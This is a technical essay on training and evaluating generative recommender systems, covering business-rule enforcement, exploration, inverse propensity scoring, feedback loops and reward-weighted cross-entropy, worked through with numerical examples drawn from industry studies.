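For example, suppose a slate of four slots must include two new items, so $R/K = 0.5$, and $\eta = 3$. The model gives three familiar items probabilities of 0.38, 0.30 and 0.12, and three new items 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. For simplicity, these probabilities stay fixed as the slate fills. Only one of the four most probable items is new.

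| Slot | Price λ | Best familiar item | Best new item | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10 | New |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.06 + 0.22 = 0.28 | Familiar |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.06 + 1.00 = 1.06 | New |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.04 + 0.22 = 0.26 | Familiar |

The probabilities of the chosen items add up to 0.84, the highest total possible for a slate with two new items. Without the rule, the total would have been 0.90.

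A fixed bonus of 0.10 for new items would also have worked for this user, but not for one with stronger habits. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15 for familiar items and 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 for new ones, the fixed bonus puts only one new item on the slate, while the moving bonus again puts two. The step size of the moving bonus needs tuning. With $\eta = 1$, the bonus falls too slowly for the first user, who gets three new items and a total of only 0.58.

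In this example the slate cannot miss its quota. The price is at least 1 whenever the slate is on or behind schedule, and no familiar item's probability can beat a bonus of 1. When items contribute by degrees, Moor and colleagues prove only that the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{b_{\max} - R/K},$$

where $b_{\max}$ is the largest contribution any item can make. The bound gets looser as the target approaches the most that any slate could deliver. A larger step tightens it, but the proven limit on lost relevance includes a term that grows with $\eta K$, so strict enforcement can cost relevance. That second limit also assumes the model's scores shift by normally distributed random amounts as the slate fills, which real scores need not do.

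The researchers tested the method on Spotify playlists, the shelves of Spotify's home page and Amazon sports goods. They compared it with re-ranking after generation, fixed weights during generation, and two bandit algorithms that learned the weights by trial. For almost every target, the method produced more engagement than any of these alternatives.

An online test then re-ranked 600,000 personalised playlists for about a million users to raise the share of streams going to a designated group of tracks. Compared with playlists built for listening alone, adaptive weights raised that share by 5.44% and fixed weights raised it by 3.60%. The headline gain of 1.8% that Moor and colleagues report is the difference between the two. They also report no loss of user satisfaction, and total minutes played did not fall. Skips rose slightly, by 0.16% with adaptive weights and 0.42% with fixed weights.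 The test shows that adaptive weights make a better trade-off than fixed weights, but changes in share don't measure how many playlists met their target.

### Putting the rules into training

Kuaishou's engineers argue that the reward used to train the model should include business needs. In their experience, patching one stage of a recommender tends to cause a new problem at another, and the patches accumulate.

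OneRec showed clips from viral content farms more often than the old system did. To reduce this, the *OneRec Technical Report* sets a desired maximum share $f$ for such clips. When their share exceeds $f$, training multiplies the reward for each one by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Exposure of viral clips fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

This result is useful because the operator got less of something it disliked with no visible downside. But the method applies a fixed penalty that is either on or off, so it can't guarantee that the share stays under the cap. If $\alpha$ were 0.8, a viral clip's reward of 0.30 would drop to 0.24, still above an ordinary clip's 0.20. A fall of 9.59% would reduce a 20% share to about 18%, but Kuaishou publishes neither the starting share nor $f$, so we can't tell whether the share fell below the cap. The report's claim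 that traditional recommenders fundamentally lack this kind of control is too strong, since a conventional ranker could also multiply its scores by $\alpha$.

A newer Kuaishou system uses moving prices in training. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe a system that predicts a user's interests and makes personalised video advertisements to match. Its reward for an output $y$ is

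$$R_{\text{feedback}}(y) - \sum_c \lambda_c(t)\,\max\big(0,\ \tau_c - R_c(y)\big).$$

The first term scores how users respond. The others penalise outputs that fall below a threshold $\tau_c$ for video quality or fit with the user's interests, with no bonus for exceeding it.

A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the kind that can hold a furnace at a set temperature, adjusts each $\lambda_c$. If $e_t$ is the shortfall at step $t$, the standard form is

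$$\lambda_t = \max\Big(0,\ K_P\,e_t + K_I\sum_{s\le t} e_s + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1})\Big).$$

The ordinary multiplier update uses only the middle term, the accumulated shortfall. Suppose the shortfall is 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 over four steps. With $K_I = 1$, the ordinary multiplier is 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. It rises slowly and is still at its peak when the model meets the threshold, so training overshoots and the multiplier then has to come down. With all three constants equal to 1, the multiplier is 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. It peaks at the first step and is already falling when the shortfall reaches zero.

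These constraints are closer to targets for improvement than to rules. Cheng and colleagues set each threshold above the model's average score before reinforcement learning, by 1.1 standard deviations for the video generator and 0.3 for the recommender. If scores were normally distributed, only about 14% of the earlier generator's videos would pass. The whole system raised advertising revenue by 1.87% compared with a generative recommender that chose among existing videos, but no test isolated the effect of the controller.

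ByteDance compared two ways of enforcing its rules: including them in the training reward and applying them only while choosing items. With the rules in the reward, the violation rate was 3.08% for rules about content types and 2.01% for rules about spacing out categories. When the rules were applied only while choosing items, the rates fell to 0.11% and 0.30%, and some of the remaining violations were of soft preferences or came from requests where the candidates made compliance impossible. The reward model's estimates of clicks and sales were slightly lower with this second method, but the difference was smaller than their normal day-to-day variation. This is good evidence that training can encourage compliance but that strict rules should be enforced when items are chosen.

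### Filtering after the model

Bans on single items are best enforced by a filter after the model. The filter works regardless of what the model has learned, and a new ban can take effect immediately, without retraining. Filtering also preserves the model's ranking of everything else. If the app bans A and rescales the remaining probabilities, B rises from 0.357 to 0.714 and C from 0.143 to 0.286, so the ratio between them stays the same. In Netflix's online test, GenPage chose from the production system's existing candidate lists, which already excluded ineligible items.

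A generative model can also filter while it generates. GenPage blocks every token that would break a rule, so it pins a row by blocking all the others at that position. With semantic IDs, the decoder blocks any prefix that cannot lead to a permitted item. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGR*, warn that waiting for complete IDs before filtering wastes computation and requires many extra candidates. They also found that, on a film dataset, 99.9% of the returned items were the same whether the decoder blocked invalid tokens before or after turning scores into probabilities.

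Rules that vary between requests are harder to apply quickly. The list of existing items is the same for everyone, but *GRACE* (2026) points out that eligibility for an advertisement depends on the user's targeting attributes. At Uber Eats, a direct implementation of the page rules made each token take about five times as long to generate. Fang and colleagues avoid much of that work by numbering the catalogue so that each rule can be applied by looking up a range of numbers. The slowdown is an engineering problem and would be the same whatever loss had been used to train the model.

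Filtering after generation works poorly when the model produces too few permitted candidates. Suppose a page needs two new items and each candidate has a 1% chance of being new. If the candidates are independent, a list of 50 contains at least two new items in only 9% of requests, while a list of 512 does so in 96%. Beam search is likely to do worse, because its candidates share prefixes and tend to resemble each other.

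Using Amazon data, Spotify's researchers tried to include more camping and cycling products in recommendations. These products made up about 15% of the catalogue, but a model trained only for relevance rarely recommended them, so re-ranking its finished slates could not reach high targets for these products, however much weight the re-ranking gave to the requirement.

A look-ahead rule inside the decoder fixes this for many slate quotas. ByteDance's system flags any candidate that would leave too few slots to meet a minimum. In the four-slot example, it would allow two familiar items and then require two new ones, for the same total of 0.84 as Spotify's method. But the system checks each rule separately, so rules can still conflict. For example, the last slot might need a new item when the only one left is a livestream and another rule forbids two livestreams in a row.

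Quotas over all traffic are the hardest constraints to enforce with a filter, because somebody must decide which requests to change to meet them. Suppose a cap allows 100,000 showings of viral clips a day, and each showing adds 0.2 minutes of viewing in the afternoon and 1.0 in the evening. A filter that blocks these clips once the cap is reached may use up the whole allowance by evening and gain 20,000 minutes. Showing a clip only when it adds more than 0.5 minutes would save the allowance for the evening and gain up to 100,000.

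The same applies to minimum quotas. In the earlier case with gaps between 0 and 2.4 minutes, showing new clips only where the gap is below 0.48 minutes loses an average of 0.24 minutes per new clip. Forcing a new clip into every fifth request would meet the same quota but lose an average of 1.2 minutes, five times as much.

Page rules also don't control the overall mix of recommendations. Netflix enforced GenPage's page rules during generation, but in its online test it still saw unintended shifts in the balance between new and established titles and between series and films. Wang and colleagues don't consider these shifts necessarily bad, but an operator with a quota for either balance would need to control it separately.

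### How much this counts against cross-entropy

Business constraints show that cross-entropy does not fully describe what the operator wants, but they are a weak reason to replace it as a training target, because almost any other target would need the same enforcement. A model trained to maximise retention could also recommend an unlicensed film, and ByteDance's violation rates stayed at 2% to 3% even when the reward included the rules.

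The objection to next-item cross-entropy is stronger for quotas, because the decoder must choose which permitted items to show, and it can choose well only if the model's scores are good. Spotify's decoder adds an adjustment for the quota to the model's next-item probability. Even when it finds the most probable slate that meets the quota, another permitted slate may bring more clicks, listening time or return visits.

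Suppose two new clips both count towards a quota, and people who see the second are twice as likely to click it as people who see the first. If the old recommender showed the first three times as often, the model may give the first a probability of 0.15 and the second 0.10. The decoder will then meet the quota with the first clip, which is less appealing. A better way to enforce the quota would lead to the same choice, because the error is in the scores. Errors like this are especially likely for new items, which quotas often exist to help, because the old recommender has rarely shown them.

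## Logs without exploration

The log contains few responses to items that the old recommender rarely showed, and none to items it never showed. No loss function can recover the missing responses, so replacing cross-entropy does not solve this problem. Next-item training makes it worse, because it treats an absent item as an unlikely one. Each new model's recommendations then supply the next model's training data.

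### Support

The support of a logging policy μ in context $x$ is the set of items with $\mu(a \mid x) > 0$. Suppose the old recommender in the invented example had shown A 75% of the time, B 25% of the time and C never. People click A with probability 0.10 and B with probability 0.20, as before. Nobody knows how they would respond to C. They might click it 40% of the time, or never.

For given contexts, the probability of a log with showings $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is

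$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \mu(a_i \mid x_i)\,P(y_i \mid x_i, a_i).$$

This product doesn't include the response to C, because no $a_i$ is C. Every possible log is therefore equally probable whether people love C or hate it. In both cases, a cross-entropy model learns 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and zero for C, and using another loss or a larger dataset would not make the cases distinguishable.

The operator needs to know whether people like C, since C gets the most clicks if they do and B gets the most if they don't. Suppose training produces a policy that shows C with probability $p$ and B otherwise. It loses $0.2(1-p)$ clicks per showing if people like C, and $0.2p$ if they don't. One of these losses is at least 0.1 whatever $p$ is, and a policy that sometimes shows A does even worse.

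A log doesn't need to cover the whole catalogue, though. It only has to cover the items that some policy under consideration would show.

### Rare, absent and unrecorded items

An item can be scarce in a log for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

| What happened | Kind of problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The service rarely showed the item | Variance: the estimate is right on average but imprecise | More data, or a method that accepts some bias for less noise |
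| The service never showed the item | Identification: unlimited data would not settle the answer | Show the item, or guess from similar ones |
| The service showed the item but kept no record | Logging: the evidence existed and the service discarded it | Record every exposure and its probability |

Next-item training data usually leave out items that people were shown but ignored, so an item with 1,000 showings and no clicks looks the same as one that was never shown. Clicks alone also can't separate exposure from appeal. Item A's 0.07 probability of being shown and clicked could come from 70% exposure and a 10% click rate once shown, or from 10% exposure and a 70% click rate.

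Recording which items the system shows fixes this for future logs, but users don't necessarily dislike the items they ignore. A user with little time may pick only one of several appealing items, as Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure*.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimates the value of a new policy from an old policy's log. The propensity of an item is the probability $\mu(a \mid x)$ that the old policy would show it. Each showing $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, the new policy's probability of making it divided by the old policy's. If $v_i$ is the outcome of that showing, the estimate is the weighted average

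$$\hat J_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_n v_n}{n}, \qquad w_i = \pi(a_i \mid x_i)\,/\,\mu(a_i \mid x_i).$$

Items that the new policy would show more often than the old one get more weight. On average the old policy cancels out:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\,v(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,v(x,a).$$

This requires a log of all exposures, clicked or not, with their propensities. Every item that π might show must have a positive propensity. The recorded context must also include whatever influenced both the old recommender's choice and the user's response, which rules out the case where only C's hidden fans saw C.

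Suppose the operator has the original log, in which C had a 5% chance of being shown, and wants to know how many clicks the app would get by always showing C. Each showing of C gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and all other showings get zero. The average is 0.05 × 0.40 × 20 = 0.40, which is correct, but the variance per row is

$$0.05 \times 0.40 \times 20^2 - 0.40^2 = 7.84.$$

If the app showed C every time, the variance would be 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The operator therefore needs about 33 times as many logged showings for the same precision. A log of 100 showings would typically contain five of C, with two clicks, and give an estimate of 0.40. One more click would raise the estimate to 0.60. With 10,000 showings, the 95% margin of error is still ±0.055.

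Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ reduces the factor from 33 to 20. Only one row in 20 concerns C, so reducing the factor further would require information about other items. If C had a one in 2,000 chance of being shown, plain IPS would need over 3,300 times as many showings as a direct test.

If the logging policy has no chance of showing C, C never appears in the sum, and IPS estimates its value as zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the resulting bias is the new policy's expected reward from unsupported items, with the sign reversed. The bias can therefore make a policy look better or worse than it is. In the paper's example, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy has an expected reward of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy shows unsupported items 60% of the time and each has a reward of −1, IPS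 leaves out that −0.6 and values the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one, however much data is logged.

### YouTube's top-K correction

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google's engineers built this weighting into training at YouTube. The model was one of several that selected candidates from a catalogue of millions of videos. Google trained it with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of each logged recommendation in proportion to the reward $R$ that followed. The reward covered what users did over the next 4 to 10 hours.

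Without a correction, the learned policy is proportional to past exposure times reward, just as a next-item model is proportional to exposure times response. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten simulated items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old policy shows the worst item most and the best item least. The uncorrected policy gives the best item only 4.5% of the probability and favours the middling ones. Multiplying each training example by the IPS weight makes the policy converge on the best item:

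$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\,R\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

YouTube could not record μ directly, because the data came from several recommenders, some of which always made the same choice in the same situation. The team therefore trained a second softmax to estimate how often the recommenders together showed each video. They also capped the weights at $e^3$, or about 20. Raising the cap to $e^5$ reduced watch time by 0.52%, probably because a few videos that did well by chance had huge weights and distorted the training.

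The correction has a drawback on pages with several videos, since it trains the model to put nearly all its probability on the single best one. If the system draws $K$ items independently, an item's chance of appearing on the page is $1-(1-\pi)^K$. Differentiating this gives the top-K correction, an extra multiplier on each example:

$$K\,(1-\pi_\theta(a \mid x))^{K-1}.$$

With $K = 16$, the multiplier is 13.8 when an item's probability is 0.01, 0.56 when it is 0.20, and almost zero when it is 0.50. Training raises a good item's probability until the item is nearly certain to appear, then leaves the remaining probability for other items.

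In live tests, the ordinary correction nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos. It raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53% but did not detectably change watch time. Adding the top-K multiplier then raised watch time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these gains can't be added together because each improved system became the control for the next test.

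Engineers still build on IPS. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the weights to several recommendations in a row by multiplying their ratios together, but variance grows quickly with each step. If the squared weight averages 2 at each step and the steps are independent, the square of the product averages 1,024 after ten steps. IPS is therefore least precise for outcomes like retention, which follow long series of recommendations.

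### Retraining on the model's own output

Suppose the app in the original example samples from its perfectly trained model, logs the clicks, retrains on the new log and repeats. With no random noise, each round multiplies an item's share by its click chance and rescales, so after $t$ rounds

$$\pi_t(a \mid x) \propto \mu(a \mid x)\,r(x,a)^t.$$

| Policy | A | B | C | Clicks per showing | Minutes per showing |
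|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old recommender | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.80 |
| Round 1 | 0.50 | 0.357 | 0.143 | 0.179 | 1.13 |
| Round 2 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.236 | 1.40 |
| Round 3 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.297 | 1.49 |
| Round 4 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.342 | 1.43 |

C wins, although it started with a fourteenth of A's exposure. This supports Liang and Vlassis's case for small improvements and frequent retraining. But the process selects only for clicks. Viewing time peaks in round 3 and then falls towards C's 1.2 minutes.

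If the app always shows the top item instead of sampling, the next log contains only A, because the first model ranks A highest. The retrained model then gives A a probability of 1, and the app keeps showing A permanently, at 0.10 clicks per showing. Sampling doesn't help C either if its initial share is zero, because multiplying zero by 0.40 gives zero in every round.

Noise can eliminate a rare item. If C started with a share of one in a million, it would have the largest share after 18 noiseless rounds. But a log of 100,000 showings has a 96% chance of containing no click on C, and a model that fits such a log exactly will never show C again. Real models are less prone to this because they share information between similar items and contexts.

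Yang, Sun and colleagues simulated such a loop with four recommenders in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026). SASRec and Mamba4Rec score whole items, while TIGER and a version of OneRec generate semantic IDs. They trained all four with supervised learning only, leaving out OneRec's reinforcement learning stage. Language models simulated about 5,000 buyers of office products and 19,000 buyers of toys, based on real Amazon histories. In each of 15 cycles, every buyer saw five items and picked one, and the recommender was retrained on the results.

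Exposure became more concentrated for all four models. The table gives the Gini coefficient for toys. The coefficient is 0 when all items get equal exposure and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all of it.

| Model | Cycle 1 | Cycle 15 |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.598 | 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec | 0.903 | 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative models generally narrow less, because these models kept more variety between product categories and between users. By the end of the office-products simulation, the average overlap between two buyers' lists was 0.064 with OneRec and 0.223 with SASRec. But the generative models' exposure for toys was already very concentrated in the first cycle, so it had less room to become more concentrated.

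The semantic IDs of recommended items also became less varied, starting with the first token. In TIGER's recommendations of office products, the ten most common first tokens accounted for 27.0% of items in cycle 1 and 86.6% in cycle 15. Larger models lost less variety. After 15 cycles on toys, the 3-billion-parameter version of OneRec still used 129 of the 256 possible first tokens, while the 0.5-billion-parameter version used 63.

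Recommendations probably narrow more slowly on real services than in the simulation. Each simulated buyer had to pick something, so even a poor list produced a positive training example. Yang and colleagues also ran each setup only once and did not check the simulated buyers against real behaviour. The comparison between models is more informative than the speed of narrowing.

### Experiments with exploration

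Exploration means showing items partly to learn about them. Ordinary A/B tests measure its value poorly, because both groups usually share a catalogue and a training log. If exploring in the test group turns up a good video, the control group gets it too. Any drop in recommendation quality from exploring affects only the test group, so exploration can look useless or harmful.

At YouTube, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by separating the training data. They served 5% of users by sampling from the model's probabilities and another 5% by always taking the top items. Each group's model trained on data from its own group and from the other 90% of users. Watch time was 0.07% higher in the group with exploration.

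In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) split the videos as well as the users in an experiment on a Google short-video platform with billions of users, presumably YouTube Shorts. Two groups of users each received their own random portion of the videos, for example 5% of users with 5% of videos. One group's recommender reserved slots for new and little-watched videos. A video no longer qualified for these slots once it had enough positive responses, and the researchers counted only the responses it received afterwards.

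| Positive responses after the help ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

These results are strong evidence that the ordinary recommender was missing good videos. If exploration had only given weak videos a brief lift, the gain would have vanished at the higher thresholds.

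To test whether users benefit from a larger pool of successful videos, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, based on predicted survey answers, fell roughly in proportion to the reduction in discoverable videos, and the loss grew over time. This suggests that discovering more videos would help, but hiding random videos isn't quite the reverse of adding explored ones.

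In a further experiment, two models shared a catalogue but trained on separate logs, one with exploratory data and the other with ordinary data. Over three months, the model trained on exploratory data satisfied users more, and its advantage kept growing. Both models ran in the same serving system without exploration, so the gain came from the data.

The team also tested exploration that depends on how uncertain the model is. Their neural linear bandit treats the last layer of the ranking network as a linear regression, which gives each prediction a standard error. The system then draws a random score around each prediction and ranks videos by these draws. If one video has a predicted score of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.01, and another has 0.25 with a standard error of 0.10, the second will rank higher in about 31% of draws. If its score really is lower, this will happen less often as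 data accumulate. In a six-week test, positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users rose.

### A log with random insertions

Kuaishou has published KuaiRand, a dataset collected while the service sometimes replaced one video in a user's list with a random one from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these insertions with ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 33.6% of a video's length when the recommender chose it and 13.3% when it was inserted at random.

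Response rates measured in an ordinary log may therefore fall sharply when the service shows items more widely, as with C's hidden fans. The comparison doesn't establish that good matching caused the difference, since position, timing and the mix of videos also differed. The ranking of content categories by watch time stayed roughly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but their ranking by click rate changed more, with a correlation of only 0.44.

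The ordinary log also has gaps in coverage. Of the 7,274 videos that these users saw through random insertion, 1,788 never appeared in their logged ordinary recommendations. The recommender may have given some of these videos a small chance of being shown, but the ordinary log contains no evidence about how these users would respond to them.

Random insertions can also correct the averages in an ordinary log. Zhang and colleagues spent nine days measuring the gap in each category between the watch rates of ordinary recommendations and random insertions. They then subtracted each category's gap from its ordinary average over the next eight days, which reduced the mean error from 0.185 to 0.025. Subtracting the same overall gap from every category reduced it to 0.053.

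Knowing the exposure probabilities doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. In a simulation where the old policy rarely showed some of the relevant items, 60,000 showings with exact IPS weights gave only the precision of about 3,200. KuaiRand's logs omit each video's position and the probability of an insertion, and an analyst can't reconstruct either from the published data.

### Choosing a policy the log can support

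When a company has several candidate policies but can test only a few, it can prefer those that its log covers well. Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, does this for recommenders with separate retrieval and ranking stages. Changing the retrieval model changes which items the ranker can choose, so a new combination may depend on items that the log barely covers. CASP scores each policy by its estimated value minus a penalty $\lambda$ times its support burden:

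$$B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid x)^2}{\mu(a \mid x)}.$$

In a two-stage system, each probability is that of the retrieval choice times that of the final item. The burden is the average squared IPS weight. If outcomes lie between 0 and $M$, the variance of the IPS estimate is at most $M^2B/n$. With the original exposures and true click rates, the invented example gives:

| Policy | Clicks per showing | Burden | Score, λ = 0.05 | Score, λ = 0.005 |
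|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Always B | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Always C | 0.40 | 20.0 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| Sample from the cross-entropy model | 0.179 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

CASP picks the cross-entropy model with the larger penalty, because that model stays close to the old recommender, and picks C with the smaller one. $\lambda$ therefore determines whether the company acts on the thin evidence that C is better.

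Chapagain tested CASP on film ratings from MovieLens, with an artificial logging policy and four retrieval methods. Choosing by estimated value alone led to a policy with an estimated value of 0.888, but about two thirds of its probability was on choices the logging policy could never make. Using CASP led to a policy with an estimated value of 0.831 and almost no such choices. The first policy's burden was 658 million and the second's was 39.6, but the first figure is so large mostly because the software replaces zero probabilities with a tiny number.

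Nobody knows which of these two policies would do better with real users. In Chapagain's simulations, where the true values are known, CASP averaged 0.715 and the best competing method 0.722. CASP is a sensible safeguard against relying on estimates that the logged data don't support, but it won't help the service discover a good item it has never shown.

### Search, links and semantic IDs

People also find items through search, links and friends, so an item can enter the log even if the recommender never shows it. These routes widen the log's support unevenly. People search for titles and creators they have heard of, which helps a famous film much more than a new creator's clip.

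The people who do search for C are also unusual. If 90% of them watch it, that is only weak evidence that someone who came across it in a feed would watch it too. IPS can't easily correct for this, because the service doesn't know the probability that a given user would have searched.

Semantic IDs can also let a model give C a reasonable score without any data on C itself, if C's ID starts with the same tokens as those of several popular clips. This is especially useful for items added after training. But if C was available during training and never received an interaction, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives C's final token zero probability after the tokens before it. Any higher score comes from the model generalising before it fits the log perfectly.

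Generalising from similar items is a reasonable guess, and often the only one available. Sachdeva and colleagues include it among their remedies for missing support, along with banning unsupported items and limiting how often a policy may show them. But a guess of 0.40 for C is right if people like it and wrong by 0.40 if they don't, and nothing in the log shows which is true. Zhao and colleagues similarly swap other items into logged histories and use a model to predict the responses. Their recommendations improved on three public datasets, but the response model is trained on the same log, so its predictions for unseen items still need testing on people.

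Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of extrapolation in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*. They simulated users' responses to 1,000 films, 200 of which the old policy could never show. Policies that predicted responses to the new films from features such as genre sometimes did much worse than the old policy. A safer method, required to keep at least 95% of the old policy's value, almost always did so but rarely showed a new film.

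### What exploration costs

How much exploration worsens recommendations depends on how the service explores. In the KuaiRand comparison, a randomly chosen video was watched about 60% less than an ordinary recommendation. If that gap held across the service, making 1% of showings random would reduce average viewing per showing by about 0.6%. For comparison, OneRec raised time spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.54%, although the two measures differ. Choosing randomly from a full catalogue could be worse, since Kuaishou had already removed spam from the pool. Chen and colleagues ruled out fully random recommendations at YouTube because some would be inappropriate.

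Sampling among items the model already rates highly harms recommendations much less than sampling from all items. At YouTube, it had no detectable effect on watch time. It also explores less, because an item that never makes the shortlist is never shown.

A recommender cannot test every item in every context. Estimating one item's click rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 showings if the rate is near 40%. Testing a million items in a thousand kinds of context would take 370 billion showings. Kuaishou receives 400,000 requests a second, so testing one item per request would take nearly eleven days of its traffic.

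Services therefore have to choose what to explore. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning from the log about the items it covers and experimenting only with those it lacks. Kiyohara and colleagues spread the experiments over several deployments. When a new policy exceeds the safety threshold, the next one can use part of the margin to try unfamiliar items.

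## Keeping cross-entropy and adding weights or conditions

An engineer can accept all four objections and still keep cross-entropy. Cross-entropy trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its training examples, so the engineer can give more weight to examples with good outcomes or add the desired outcome to the model's inputs. Both changes work with existing logs and ordinary training code, and neither requires the old recommender's exposure probabilities. Replacing the loss can also make retrieval worse. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the top of the list but lowered recall among hundreds of candidates on all five datasets they studied.

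### A lower bound on the value of a policy

Weighting examples by reward has a mathematical justification, which Liang and Vlassis derive from the formula behind inverse propensity scoring. To remove the formula's noisy ratio, π/μ, they use the inequality $z \ge 1 + \ln z$, which holds for every positive $z$ and is an equality only at $z = 1$. With $z = \pi/\mu$ and values that are never negative,

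$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \mu\,\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,v \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \mu\,v\Big(1+\ln\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big) = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_a \mu(a\mid x)\,v(x,a)\ln\pi(a\mid x) + \text{const}.$$

The constant doesn't depend on π. To raise the bound using a log of $n$ showings with outcomes $R_i$, the engineer minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,\ln p_\theta(a_i\mid x_i).$$

This is reward-weighted cross-entropy. By the same argument as for the unweighted loss, its minimiser is proportional to $\mu \cdot v$.

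Suppose the app in the invented example keeps all its showings, clicked or not, and weights each by the minutes watched. Multiplying each item's exposure by its average minutes gives 0.14 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.06 for C, so the model learns probabilities of 0.175, 0.75 and 0.075. Sampling from these probabilities gives 1.93 minutes per showing, up from 0.80 under the old recommender. The bound guarantees at least 1.29 minutes. Always showing B would give 2.4 minutes, but the bound for that policy is minus infinity because it includes the logarithm of A's zero probability. Maximising the bound therefore improves on the old recommender but does not produce the best policy.

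Weighting by next-day return achieves much less. The return rates of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.53 are so close that the weights barely change the exposures, and A keeps a probability of 0.689. Liang and Vlassis point out that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But it does change the policy the model learns from the weighted loss. If engineers knew the three return rates and subtracted 0.47 from each, the model would learn probabilities of 0.40, 0.43 and 0.17.

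They can't do the same with the raw outcomes, because a user who stayed away would get a weight of −0.47. A negative weight trains the model to lower the probability of an item in the log, which moves probability to items nobody has tried. Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn in *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* (2026) that users typically like those items less.

Frequent retraining partly makes up for weak weights, as it does with clicks. If the app samples from each new model and retrains with return as the weight, C overtakes the other two items after 28 noiseless rounds, which is four weeks of daily retraining.

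### Exponential weights

A different bound lets the engineer choose how far to move in one step. Liang and Vlassis subtract a penalty for straying from the old recommender, $\beta$ times the KL divergence between π and μ. In any one context,

$$\sum_a \pi\,v - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\ln Z, \qquad \pi^*(a\mid x) = \frac{\mu(a\mid x)\,e^{v(x,a)/\beta}}{Z},$$

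where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The right-hand side is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. A large $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to μ, and a small one moves it towards the best item in the log.

To train a model towards $\pi^*$, the engineer weights each example's cross-entropy by $e^{v/\beta}$. Subtracting the same number from every value in a context leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged, so the choice of zero no longer matters. Liang and Vlassis subtract the old policy's average value, which leaves the advantage, meaning how much better an item does than a typical showing:

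$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\big(\mathrm{adv}(x_i,a_i)/\beta\big)\,\ln p_\theta(a_i\mid x_i).$$

In the example, the advantages for return are −0.0075 for A, 0.0125 for B and 0.0425 for C. With $\beta = 0.01$, each showing of A gets a weight of 0.47, each showing of B gets 3.5 and each showing of C gets 70. The table compares the resulting policies, assuming the app samples from them.

| Weight on each logged showing | A | B | C | Minutes | Chance of return |
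|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.80 | 0.4875 |
| Minutes watched | 0.175 | 0.750 | 0.075 | 1.93 | 0.4988 |
| Return, yes or no | 0.689 | 0.256 | 0.054 | 0.82 | 0.4878 |
| Exponential, estimated return, β = 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.281 | 0.076 | 0.89 | 0.4894 |
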